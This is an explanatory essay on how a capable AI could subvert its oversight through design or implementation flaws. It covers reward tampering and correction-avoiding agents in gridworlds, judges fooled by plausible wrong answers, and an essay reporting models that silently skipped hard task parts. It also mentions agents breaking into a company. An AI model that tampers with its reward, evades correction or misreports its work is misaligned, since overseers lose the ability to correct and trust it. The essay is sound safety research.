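# How a capable AI could subvert its oversight system through flaws in design or implementation

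## What an oversight system is and how the worry was first stated

An oversight system is the set of people, programs and records that judge what an AI does, reward or penalise it, and correct it when it goes wrong. Developers rely on such systems because nobody can write down in advance everything a capable AI should do, so they watch its behaviour and steer it towards what they want. The worry is that the system may contain a flaw. The flaw does no harm while the AI is too weak to find and exploit it, but a stronger AI might do both. Its overseers could then lose control of it while their monitoring still showed nothing wrong.

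Writers on AI safety have mostly described this worry as it applies to reinforcement learning, one way of building AI, so a few of its terms need defining first.

### Policies, rewards and training

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in an *environment*, such as a game, a conversation or a company's computer network. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The agent's *policy* is the rule that sets the probability of each available action for every observation. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers.

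A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent did. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, training usually aims for a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training repeats a cycle in which the agent acts, a program computes the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the adjustable numbers so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely and the others less likely.

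An agent might be trained to keep a company's books. At the end of each month it can either reconcile two accounts or copy last month's balance, and at first it does each about half the time. An accountant checks the result and gives 1 for a reconciled balance and 0 for a copied one. After enough months of training, the agent reconciles almost every time. But the learning algorithm receives only the accountant's scores, not her reasons for them. If she cannot tell a copied balance from a reconciled one, both earn 1, and training stops favouring reconciliation.

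A program learning a video game can use the score as its reward, but most of what people want from an AI has no score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes that a user give feedback on records of the agent's behaviour. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and it supplies the rewards while the agent trains. Leike and colleagues wanted to rule out degenerate solutions, such as an agent exploiting a bug in its simulated environment. They used the term "agent alignment problem" for the general task of creating agents whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions.

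### The parts of an oversight system

The *overseer* is the person, group or program that judges the agent's actions. The bookkeeping agent's overseer is the accountant. The oversight system is the accountant and everything she depends on, which is much more than a reward model.

The overseer sees a ledger, and perhaps a summary that the agent wrote, but not the agent's computations. To judge the work, she may check the sums against bank statements, ask the agent to explain an entry, or just go by her impression. Software then turns her judgement into a reward. One program stores the rating she enters, a reward model uses it to score the thousands of entries she never read, and another program sends the resulting number to the learning algorithm.

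Other programs keep the ledger, the ratings and a log of the commands the agent ran. Without these records, nobody could find out later what happened. Somebody also needs a way to correct the agent, whether by training it further, restoring an earlier version, taking away its access to the bank account or switching it off.

Any of these parts can have a flaw in its design or implementation. *Subversion* means making the oversight system stop doing its job, possibly while it still appears to work. Suppose the bookkeeping agent could alter the stored ratings. The accountant would still rate entries, and the entries might look fine to her, but her opinion would no longer affect what the agent learned.

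### Wei Dai on designs that are hard to test

This topic takes its wording from a sentence in Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, published on 17 July 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early writing on AI safety. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency design. He has written about AI safety and decision theory for many years, and discussed several of the questions below with Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. In the 2013 post, he was arguing with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that then hoped to build a "Friendly AI" directly. Dai took this to mean a superintelligent AI that would take charge of the universe and waste as little of its potential value as possible.

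Dai objected that such an AI needs an enormous amount of philosophy. To know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about, it needs a complete moral philosophy, which seems to depend on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It also needs sound decision theory and epistemology, or it may keep making the same wrong decisions forever. People have not settled these questions, and Dai saw three ways for a builder to deal with that.

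One approach is to solve the philosophical problems first and code the answers into the AI, which Dai called normative AI. The builders would then have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI could meet until the end of the universe. Another approach is to understand the process of doing philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai called this white-box metaphilosophical AI. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. He thought this second approach might be the most promising, though he saw no clear hint of how to begin.

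The remaining option is black-box metaphilosophical AI, in which the builders program the AI to use the minds of one or more human philosophers but don't understand how those minds do philosophy. Ordinary oversight resembles this in that the accountant's approval determines what the agent learns, though nobody has written down how she decides whether to approve.

Dai had two complaints about black-box designs. The first is that people find it hard to test or debug something they do not understand. The second applies to designs such as the one that Paul Christiano, another writer on AI safety, had called indirect normativity. The 2012 version of Christiano's plan relied on the conclusions a human would reach in a benign simulated environment. An AI with such a goal has to become very powerful before it can work out those conclusions and so determine the values it is meant to follow. Builders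 could not test the design safely, because a small and harmless version would produce no philosophical answers worth checking. Dai also saw no clear reason why the AI would avoid causing a disaster before it had worked out the answers.

One commenter thought the testing problem was less severe. He pointed out that the black box contains people, and that engineers could test it by ordinary means once they could run a human brain as a computer program. The AI would only have to protect the box and evaluate it, and engineers could try that out on simpler boxes first. Dai admitted that he had misread the proposal. He had assumed the AI itself would develop the brain-copying technology. He then doubted that the plan could be ready in time, because cruder brain-inspired AI would probably come before faithful copies of brains.

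He returned to testing in 2019, in the comments under his post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Researchers might build models of how people do philosophy and keep improving them wherever a test turns up an error. The models could still fail on whole classes of philosophical problem that nobody tests for because nobody has realised they exist. The accountant has the same problem, since she can test the bookkeeping agent only on frauds she has thought of.

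### The alien overseer

The thought experiment appears in an exchange between Dai and Christiano in the comments under the 2013 post. The exchange seems to date from about 2015, since Christiano mentions economic history from "0-2015AD". Christiano later led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and was at the Alignment Research Center when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2021).

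Christiano had two newer designs in mind. In one, an AI answers questions by predicting the overseer's considered judgement. In the other, a reinforcement learner is rewarded according to the overseer's evaluation of its actions. He asked why either should be untestable, or dangerous in the meantime. Dai replied that testing the AI would be either uninformative or risky. If it is too weak to model its overseer, its answers will be poor and give no clue to how safe it will eventually be. If it is strong enough, a bug in the design or implementation might let it run out of control.

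Christiano denied that the AI had to be superhuman. He thought human-level abilities, or perhaps less, would be enough. Dai was not persuaded. He argued that a human asked to please a human overseer can ask himself what he would want in the overseer's place, whereas an AI would have to build a model of the overseer from scratch, including the overseer's philosophical abilities. Dai considered that a superhuman feat.

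So Christiano proposed a case without the shortcut. You are the AI, and your overseer is a superintelligent alien whose values and philosophical views are very different from yours. You are really trying to earn its reward or give answers that it will score highly. Christiano thought this would go quite well for the alien, because you could pursue its values nearly as well as if they were your own. He asked Dai whether he thought you would fail to satisfy the alien, or whether your position differed in some important way from that of a subhuman AI serving humans.

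Dai accepted the first part of the story. As long as his intelligence did not exceed the alien's, he would probably do what Christiano had suggested. He would avoid anything the alien would find terrible, gather resources, keep the alien safe and leave it in effective control of those resources. Dai then continued the story past Christiano's ending, supposing that the alien came to trust him enough to raise his cognitive abilities above its own. He wrote that he could then very well cause a disaster from the alien's point of view, and he gave two ways this might happen.

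He might misunderstand some fine point of the alien's values, as Dai spelled out. As he becomes more capable, his model of the alien becomes more precise, until he decides that it is as good as the original. Consulting the alien then seems like a waste of effort, and he takes control of the resources because he thinks he can serve its values more efficiently by using them directly. He means well, but he doesn't know that his model is slightly wrong in a place that matters a great deal, and he acts on a disastrous version of what the alien cares about.

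Dai wrote that he might instead cause the disaster by "subverting the system through some design or implementation flaw". He spent half a sentence on the idea and gave no example. You might understand exactly what the alien values and still find a flaw in the machinery that scores you. Christiano had stipulated only that you are trying to win the game. While you are weaker than the alien, serving it well may be the only way to win that you can find, but with greater abilities you may find a way that doesn't involve the alien, such as gaining access to the machinery that produces the score.

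The two routes call for different remedies. Christiano suggested in the thread that an agent that misunderstands its overseer could correct the misunderstanding by asking more questions, as long as it still asks them. More questions do not help when the agent already knows the answers and the flaw is in the system that judges it.

Dai concluded from both that his behaviour while he was less capable than the aliens would not be a very good indication of how safe he would eventually be. On either route, he first serves the aliens well, and this period looks the same as it would if no disaster were coming. In the story, his good service also persuades the aliens to go ahead with the upgrade.

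To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the alien initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its oversight of you has a fatal flaw, and that without a flaw you would pass every test. If the flaw could be found only by a mind above the alien's level, you would pass every test even with the flaw, so after a thousand passes the alien should still put the chance at 20%. If such a flaw instead had a 50% chance of showing up during testing, a clean record would lower the estimate to about 11% (0.1 divided by 0.9). How strong this evidence is therefore depends on how often such flaws come to light early. Christiano thought a slightly weaker agent could usually notice them in time. Dai's "not a very good indication" allows that a clean record is some evidence, but it puts him close to the first, more pessimistic case.

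Dai wrote later in the thread that, in practice, he would be very reluctant to press a button that might give any black-box design he had seen superhuman abilities. He would hesitate even if he had theoretical grounds for thinking it safe, and even after fixing every problem found in tests at lower computing power. He thought time pressure, from an AI race or something similar, would be basically the only reason to press it. Christiano agreed in part and asked whether Dai had some further reason to expect that a failure would be catastrophic. Dai said he had no specific reason, but he expected that failures involving large amounts of computing power could easily be catastrophic, and he distrusted theoretical arguments to the contrary.

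## Flaws in the design and flaws in the implementation

When Dai imagined subverting the alien's system, he mentioned a design or implementation flaw but didn't elaborate. The distinction matters because a check that finds one kind of flaw will often miss the other.

To get the behaviour they want from an agent, designers write a plan for scoring and correcting it, and engineers build a system from that plan. A *design flaw* is a fault in the plan, so it is present even if the engineers follow the plan exactly. An *implementation flaw* is a difference between the plan and what the engineers built.

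For the scoring part of an oversight system, the definitions fit in one line. Let h be a complete history of what the agent did and what came of it. Let W(h) be the score the designers would want h to receive if they knew all about it, P(h) the score that follows from the plan, and B(h) the score that the finished system delivers. Then

B(h) − W(h) = [P(h) − W(h)] + [B(h) − P(h)].

The design error is P(h) − W(h), and the implementation error is B(h) − P(h). Both may be zero for every history that anyone has seen. A flaw does no harm until the agent brings about a history where either error is nonzero. The two errors can also cancel, in which case fixing a bug makes the system worse.

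Suppose the plan is to give the bookkeeping agent a reward of 1 whenever the ledger agrees with the bank statement. If a programmer compares only whole pounds, a ledger that is 60p out can still earn 1, which is an implementation flaw. If the program follows the plan exactly but the agent can force an agreement by entering an invented "miscellaneous expense", the flaw is in the design. Engineers could test the program, review it line by line, or even prove mathematically that it matches the plan, and they would still not catch the invented expense. Somebody has to compare the plan with what the designers want, very little of which they wrote down.

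### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose the designers rule out invented expenses, and their rule now gives the right score in every situation they can think of, but they are only considering an agent that can do nothing except write in the ledger. Two years later the company lets the agent make payments, and it can produce an agreement by shifting money between accounts on the last day of the month. This is a design flaw, because the engineers built what the designers planned and the plan gives this trick a 1.

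The manager's decision to give the agent access to payments could count as either kind of flaw, depending on whether the designers wrote down their assumption that it would have none. If the plan includes the condition "the agent cannot make payments", an engineer can check it, and granting access is a flaw in the implementation because the system no longer matches the plan. If the designers never wrote the condition down, there was nothing to check, and the flaw is in the design. I don't think this makes the distinction useless, because writing an assumption down lets a routine inspection find a fault that nobody would otherwise look for.

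The flaw is harder to classify when a correct program runs on a computer that the agent can affect. Suppose a proof shows that the reward program computes the rule exactly. If the agent can alter the computer's memory, it can change the score after the program has produced it, so the delivered score is wrong even though the code is correct. This is an implementation flaw if the plan required a separate, locked-down machine and the engineers didn't provide one, but a design flaw if the designers specified the rule and never mentioned the machine.

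Some of this problem remains however careful everyone is. A reward rule is an abstract function from histories to numbers, but something physical has to compute it, such as a sensor, a processor or a person. For any physical thing, some sequence of actions would alter or replace it, and the planned function would then no longer determine the reward. If a person computes the reward, the sequence might involve threats or lies. Engineers can make such sequences extremely hard to carry out, but they can't build a perfect copy of the function, so B(h) differs from P(h) for some history in every real system. The difference matters in practice only if the agent can reach such a history.

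### Reward gaming and reward tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* makes a different distinction, based on what the agent does. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a badly specified reward. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

To illustrate reward gaming, Leike and colleagues reproduced an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and then trained a new agent on its scores. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Their example of tampering was a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. They admitted such examples were somewhat contrived.

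Either kind of flaw can make either kind of behaviour possible, as the bookkeeping agent shows.

| | Design flaw | Implementation flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | The rule rewards any agreement, so the agent invents an expense. | The program ignores pence, so the agent leaves small errors in place. |
| Reward tampering | The plan keeps the accountant's ratings in a folder that the agent has to be able to edit. | The plan forbids edits, but an administrator set the permissions wrongly. |

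Gaming and tampering also require different fixes. In principle, a more accurate reward model solves gaming, but Leike and colleagues considered whether this works in practice to be one of the biggest open questions. Greater accuracy doesn't help against an agent that overwrites the result. They suggested countering tampering by strengthening the software, the hardware and the feedback that trains the reward model. An agent, they wrote, might interfere with that feedback, the observations the reward model uses, the code that implements the model, or the machine register that holds the reward.

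*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives an example of feedback going wrong without any hacking. A user wants diamonds, and an expert has correctly told the agent so. Each attempt to find a diamond succeeds 25% of the time, whereas rocks are always available. The agent can also ask a fool, who answers "rock" whatever the user wants. The agent has two moves and earns 1 each time it gathers whatever the latest feedback named. Two attempts at a diamond earn 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Asking the fool and then picking up a rock earns 0 + 1 = 1, so an agent that maximizes reward asks the fool. Treating all feedback as equally good is a design flaw, as is relying on an overseer who knows less than the agent.

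An agent can also target its observations. Everitt and Hutter imagined a self-driving car that stops driving because a bug it discovers in its GPS receiver lets it appear to be at its destination. They treated this as tampering but also called it a kind of gaming, because the reward program is intact and only receives false information. Which name fits depends on where the reward process begins. Taping a picture over a camera lens is tampering if the camera is part of that process, but gaming if the process starts with the image. Asking whether the camera works does not settle the question, because a camera with a picture taped over it still shows what is in front of it. Everitt and Hutter's test was whether the agent had pushed the relation between its observations and the facts relevant to the task outside the intended range.

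An agent that rewrites the reward program is tampering by any definition. If an agent instead changes the stored reward, the program stays the same, so an engineer who inspected only the code would find nothing wrong.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter used *causal influence diagrams*, which depict an agent's situation, to identify its reasons for tampering. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other facts and events, and diamonds for the rewards the agent is trying to maximize. A solid arrow means one thing causally influences another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

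The arrows in the diagram show whether the agent has a reason to interfere with something. The agent can affect a thing only if a path leads to it from one of the agent's decisions, and the agent gains by affecting it only if a path leads from that thing to a reward. If every path from the thing to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent has a reason to make the thing more informative but no reason to control it.

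Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state of the world at the next step, Θ₂ the reward rule in force at that step, and R₂ the reward. The agent can influence R₂ by changing the world (A₁ → S₂ → R₂) or by changing the reward rule (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂). The designers had only the first path in mind, but an agent that maximizes R₂ may have reason to use either. The diagram shows the agent's incentives, and Everitt and Hutter offered it as a guide to behaviour in the limit of increasing capability. What a particular agent does also depends on its training algorithm, its data and chance.

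They illustrated this with a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. The agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area, and at each step it receives

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be +1 and b should be −1, but the game mistakenly starts with the signs reversed. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares hold a and b, and the agent flips the sign of either number by standing on its square.

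The returns follow from the formula. The last column uses the values of a and b that the user intended.

| What the agent does | a | b | Reward per step | Worth to the user per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user and brings both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Flips a, then brings everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

Over ten steps with everything in place, the agent that accepts correction collects 10, the one that avoids it collects 20, and the one that edits the rule collects 30.

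Moving two rocks may take longer than moving one diamond. Suppose the agent could have the diamond in place with N steps left, but would need d more steps to have both rocks in place. Accepting correction then earns a reward of N, while avoiding it earns at least 2(N − d), which is more whenever N is greater than 2d. If the rocks take five extra steps, avoiding the user is certain to earn more once N is above ten. In a short enough test, the same agent might earn more by visiting the user.

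The user does worst when the agent walks around him, although it has touched no part of the reward process. Everitt and Hutter counted this as tampering too, because their definition includes the conditions under which the reward rule is supposed to stay correct, and one of those is that the agent does not walk around the user. Nobody could identify this tampering from the board alone, since a square holds the reward rule only because the designers interpret it that way. The reversed signs in the game are an implementation flaw, because the plan was to reward diamonds. The plan also had a design flaw, since it relied on a correction the agent could avoid.

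Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, ran a similar game in which the reward rule started out correct but the agent could change it by pushing words around the board. An ordinary reinforcement learner quickly learned to get more reward by changing the rule and collecting rocks. It got more reward than an agent whose objective gave it no reason to tamper, but it was much worse at collecting diamonds, so judging the agents by reward alone would have favored the wrong one.

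### Bugs met by accident and bugs that someone looks for

Most bugs do harm in proportion to how often people run into them. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's reward program gives 1 to any entry with a certain malformed date, which appears in one entry in a million. A firm that makes 10,000 entries a year would run into the bug once a century on average, and a sensible manager would leave it alone. But someone looking for bugs could use a program to try a hundred entries a second and get through a million in under three hours. Once they found the bug, they could trigger it every time.

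People who work in computer security are therefore not reassured when a bug is rare. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, treat every crash as a security problem. If a program crashes unexpectedly, its developers were wrong about how it behaves. Their belief that nobody can break into it rested on the same understanding, so it may be wrong too, and they can't rule out a vulnerability until someone explains the crash.

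In an oversight system, the counterpart of a crash is a score that nobody can explain, such as a 1 for a month when the agent plainly copied the old balance. By OpenBSD's standard, an engineer should find the cause before anybody makes the agent more capable, even though one stray point does little harm and is tempting to ignore once it is averaged with the rest.

Training falls somewhere between accident and search, because an agent that doesn't know a bug exists only has to hit it a few times for the learning algorithm to make whatever it did there more likely. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using a small language model that practised mathematics problems and was rewarded by an AI judge. The judges they used wrongly accepted some kinds of answer that contained no mathematics. For each kind, the researchers multiplied how often the model gave it at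 the start of training by how often the judge accepted it.

The model gave 256 answers per training step. If it gives a certain kind of empty answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 40% of the time, that kind earns about two undeserved rewards a step. Another kind might fool the judge 90% of the time, but if the model gives it only once in 10,000 answers, it earns one undeserved reward every 43 steps or so. Exploitation set in during 12 runs of the main experiments. In all 12, the model first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate, which was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only six of them.

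Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training to see any of this. Without planting, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers were empty, and runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The judges' glaring flaws did no harm there because the model hardly ever came across them. The prediction depends on how often a model already gives an answer, so I would not expect it to hold for an agent that could work out its judge's weaknesses by reasoning. Such an agent might go from never giving an answer to giving it every time.

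### When the evaluator is itself a trained model

Flaws in a trained judge are hard to classify as design or implementation flaws. The plan for a reward model usually specifies the data and the training procedure, but not how the network should score each input. Engineers can follow such a plan exactly and still get a network that gives high scores to nonsense. That is a design flaw, because the plan relied on training to produce an accurate judge. If the plan also sets a target, such as agreeing with the accountant on 99% of entries, a network that misses it has an implementation flaw. A network can also meet the target on ordinary entries and fail on entries that someone has chosen to fool it.

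FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, built an argument around this last problem in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful AI use other AI systems as helpers to train or check it. FAR AI expected these helpers to be exploitable by default, and the plans fail if the main system exploits them. It judged the risk highest where the helper's score is used to train the main system, because the main system can then earn reward by fooling the helper. It judged the risk lower for a tool that only inspects the system, but developers who keep adjusting the training until an expensive system passes inspection give it several chances to pass when it shouldn't.

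Its best evidence came from the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. In Go, at least, a highly skilled system still had flaws that an opponent could exploit.

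FAR AI also compared machine learning with computer security. By 2023, most attackers could not break into a major operating system, but fooling a machine learning system was often alarmingly easy. FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It cited cryptography as a reason for hope, because codebreakers outdid cipher designers for decades until ciphers appeared that have withstood every serious attack.

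Judging written answers is very different from playing Go, but more recent experiments test such judges directly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a very small language model on school arithmetic problems, with three judges of different sizes from the same family. With the smallest judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 9%. With the middle one, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% and correctness fell to 25%. With the largest, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and correctness stayed at 33%.

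Better judges clearly helped, which FAR AI's argument gives little reason to expect. But even the largest judge came to accept 47% of the wrong answers the model gave during training, up from 16% at the start. In one answer it accepted, from a somewhat larger model, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) attributes such cases to the judge not having the correct answer for comparison. The judge then measures how plausible an answer is, and training leads the model to answers that are plausible but wrong. Using several reward models together reduces the problem without removing it, according to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), partly because the reward models share some of their errors.

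Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The rubric is part of the design, and the judge that applies it is part of the implementation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, with a strong one that agreed 92% of the time. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its results on an independent medical test peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. When it was trained with the strong judge, its results were still improving when training ended.

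*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not really met grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a strong judge. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of the prompts. The strong judge had largely fixed the implementation, but the rubric was still a poor description of a good answer. The judge's high accuracy did not reveal this problem because the researchers had measured it against the same rubric.

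## Overseers that know less than the agent, and random checks

The fool in Everitt and Hutter's example gave bad feedback because he knew less than the agent about what the user wanted. A competent overseer can also know less than the agent. If the agent knows something about its work that she doesn't, it may be able to get a better score for worse work. This gap in knowledge is a design flaw that grows even if nobody changes the plan or the program. As the agent improves and the overseer doesn't, there are more and more of its actions that she can't judge.

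### Scoring an essay without reading the library

Christiano described the problem as a game in which an agent A receives a task x and produces an output y. An overseer B gives the output a score, B(x, y), and training searches for a version of A that earns high scores. But the designers care about the output's true value, U(x, y). Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates the goal as changing the scoring until A in effect maximizes U as well as it can.

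B doesn't know U, so she has to estimate it. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page on a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, gives a condition under which an estimate is good enough. B's score must be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to A. One way to write this is that, for every output y that A could produce,

E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[U(x, y)],

where E_A is the average that A would expect, given everything it knows. If the two sides are equal for every y, the output that A expects to score highest is also the one it expects to be worth most, so maximizing the score maximizes the value.

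The designers don't need strict equality. If B gave every output five points too many, A would still choose the same one. Oversight is *adequate* if the output that A expects to score highest is also the one that A expects to be most valuable. *Informed oversight*, in which B knows everything that A knows about how good an output is, is adequate as long as B scores honestly. If A expected B's better-informed estimate to be higher than its own, A would already have a reason to raise its own.

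B can still make large mistakes. If an accountant is in a hurry and misjudges entries at random, the agent can't exploit her errors, because it can't tell which entries she will overrate. It can easily exploit an accountant who is nearly always right but accepts anything labelled "miscellaneous".

In Christiano's example of a gap in knowledge, A has to write an original critical essay with the help of a library. A could copy from one of the books, and B has time to look at only a small fraction of them. With invented numbers, suppose an original essay is worth 6 and scores 6, while a copied essay is worth nothing but scores 9 unless B looks at the book it came from. If the library has 10,000 books and B looks at 50 of them at random, she finds that book 0.5% of the time. Copying then scores 0.995 × 9, or about 8.96, on average, so training favours it over honest work.

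B might be much cleverer than A and able to write a better essay. The only fact she lacks is the book's title, which A knows because A chose the book.

Arbital gives two more cases in which the overseer is smarter than the agent. In one, A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in only some of the squares. B can solve the puzzle, but her solution probably differs from A's, so she can't use it to check whether A's squares belong to a complete solution. In the other, B wants pictures of cats with no hidden message, but she can't distinguish them from pictures that have one.

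A comment on the page points out that in the Sudoku case, A can prove its answer is good by showing the remaining squares, and B can easily reward it for doing so, whereas nobody can give a short proof that a cat picture contains no hidden message. If there is a message, someone who knows how to read it can prove that it is there. Plagiarism is like the cat pictures, because one book can prove that A copied, but proving originality would require checking the whole library.

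B therefore needs evidence against the essay, and A has it. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a proposal to add a bonus to the score when A gives an informative explanation of its output. This runs into trouble when a good explanation lowers B's opinion of the work. An honest explanation of the copied essay would name the book, and A would lose all 9 points, so a bonus of 2 won't persuade A to give it. With a bonus of 20, A might choose outputs because there is a lot to reveal about them.

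B could look at A's reasoning as well as its output, but then she would need to understand something about how A works inside. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general limit on relying on behaviour alone. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can exactly imitate any other agent whose behaviour depends only on those distinctions, and the evaluator can't tell the two apart.

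### How a well-informed overseer falls behind

At the start of training, the overseer usually knows more than the agent about everything that matters. The bookkeeping agent has learned a little from the accountant's ratings, and she could explain most of what it knows. She may lose this lead as the agent learns more.

This is partly because the agent learns from results and may pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, such as a supplier whose invoices tend to be wrong after a bank holiday. The accountant can study the same invoices, but she may not find the same patterns.

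The agent may also start to reason about its choices before it makes an entry. It might consider a hundred alternatives, work out where each would lead and reject all but one. The accountant sees only the final entry. She may know far more than the agent about accounting, tax and the company, but less about this particular entry, because she doesn't know the reasoning that led to it.

She could refuse to approve anything she doesn't understand. That would be safer, but it would limit the agent to roughly her own level, and a company that wanted to use the agent's discoveries would be tempted to approve whatever had worked in the past. Judging by results has a similar weakness. If she gives the agent full marks for every month in which nobody reports a fraud, it can earn them by preventing either fraud or reports of fraud.

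The accountant also can't easily find out how much more the agent knows than she does. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. Its theory is based on the idea that an agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. A test of what the agent knows therefore gives the accountant only a lower bound on its knowledge.

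*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay, describes a gap of this kind in everyday work. It draws mainly on the author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. The author thought that AIs' ability to make their work look good was improving faster than their ability to do the work, especially where the results were hard to check. When Opus 4.5 was given a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts, typically harder ones that a program couldn't easily check, and didn't mention this in its output.

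If the author then asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model usually admitted straight away that it hadn't. An overseer could have learned at least some of the missing information by asking, but one who believed the first report would have had no reason to ask.

A second AI acting as a reviewer helped in straightforward cases. In harder ones, the first AI's account of its work sometimes convinced the reviewer that the first AI had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer's instructions described the exact type of cheating to look for. The reviewer's ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs in which the first AI cheated got less done but looked better.

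This is one person's account of using AI on tasks the author admits were unusually difficult, and some failures may have come from a lack of ability. The author saw no clear, deliberate lies and suspected that the models had picked up bad habits from training that graded hard-to-check work poorly. For tasks about as hard for future models as these were for the Opus models, the author gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and 45% that it would almost disappear. But the author thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree. Christiano's game leads to the same expectation, since better training can remove the behaviour only where somebody can recognise it.

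### Judging a random sample

Overseers rarely have time to review every action, even if they could judge each one. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had to use AI to read them, which cost roughly $400,000, and still worried about whether the AI's reports were truthful.

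Christiano proposed judging a random sample instead. He called this *counterfactual oversight* because the agent's behaviour depends on what a human would have done if involved. The summary of a $50,000 grant for the idea, Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, presents it as a compromise between leaving a system alone and having a person control each decision, an approach that becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable.

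Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a procedure in which the agent makes a decision and a random draw then determines whether the overseer will judge it. If she does, her judgement becomes training data, and training continues for as long as the agent is in use.

Developers usually collect judgements, train the agent and then put it to work. Suppose the accountant rates the January entries and the agent keeps the books alone from February. The agent might do well in January because of some pattern that stops holding later, and an agent that can read the date could behave differently once nobody is rating it. If the draw instead comes after each decision and the agent can't predict it, the agent can't distinguish the entries that somebody will judge from the rest. An agent that behaves well on the judged entries must then also behave well on the others, apart from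 chance.

An overseer can learn a lot from a modest sample. If the accountant would recognise any bad entry, and she checks 300 random entries out of 10,000 and finds none, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are bad. Sampling also gives her more time for each check. In 100 hours, she could check all 10,000 entries for 36 seconds each, or 100 of them for an hour each. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* suggests using this extra time to reduce human error.

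According to the essay on training data, developers will usually manage with a less demanding method, and this one is useful mainly because it shows that some familiar problems with training data need not become unmanageable in very capable systems. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies a related idea, in which the agent can't tell whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty may lead some misaligned agents to reveal themselves and others to behave as the designer wants.

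The guarantee covers differences between judged and unjudged decisions, but it doesn't cover mistakes by a judge who can be fooled. If B can't tell that the essay is copied, she will miss the copying whenever the draw selects that essay, and training will steadily reward copying. The accountant's figure of 1% also depends on her ability to recognise a bad entry. If she would spot only a tenth of bad entries, the same clean sample is compatible with nearly 10% of all entries being bad.

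*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) shows how easily an AI can steer a human judge. Fifty specialists in causal inference were asked to analyse some data with the help of an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis where more than one choice was defensible, a coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for. The specialists didn't know this, and they followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

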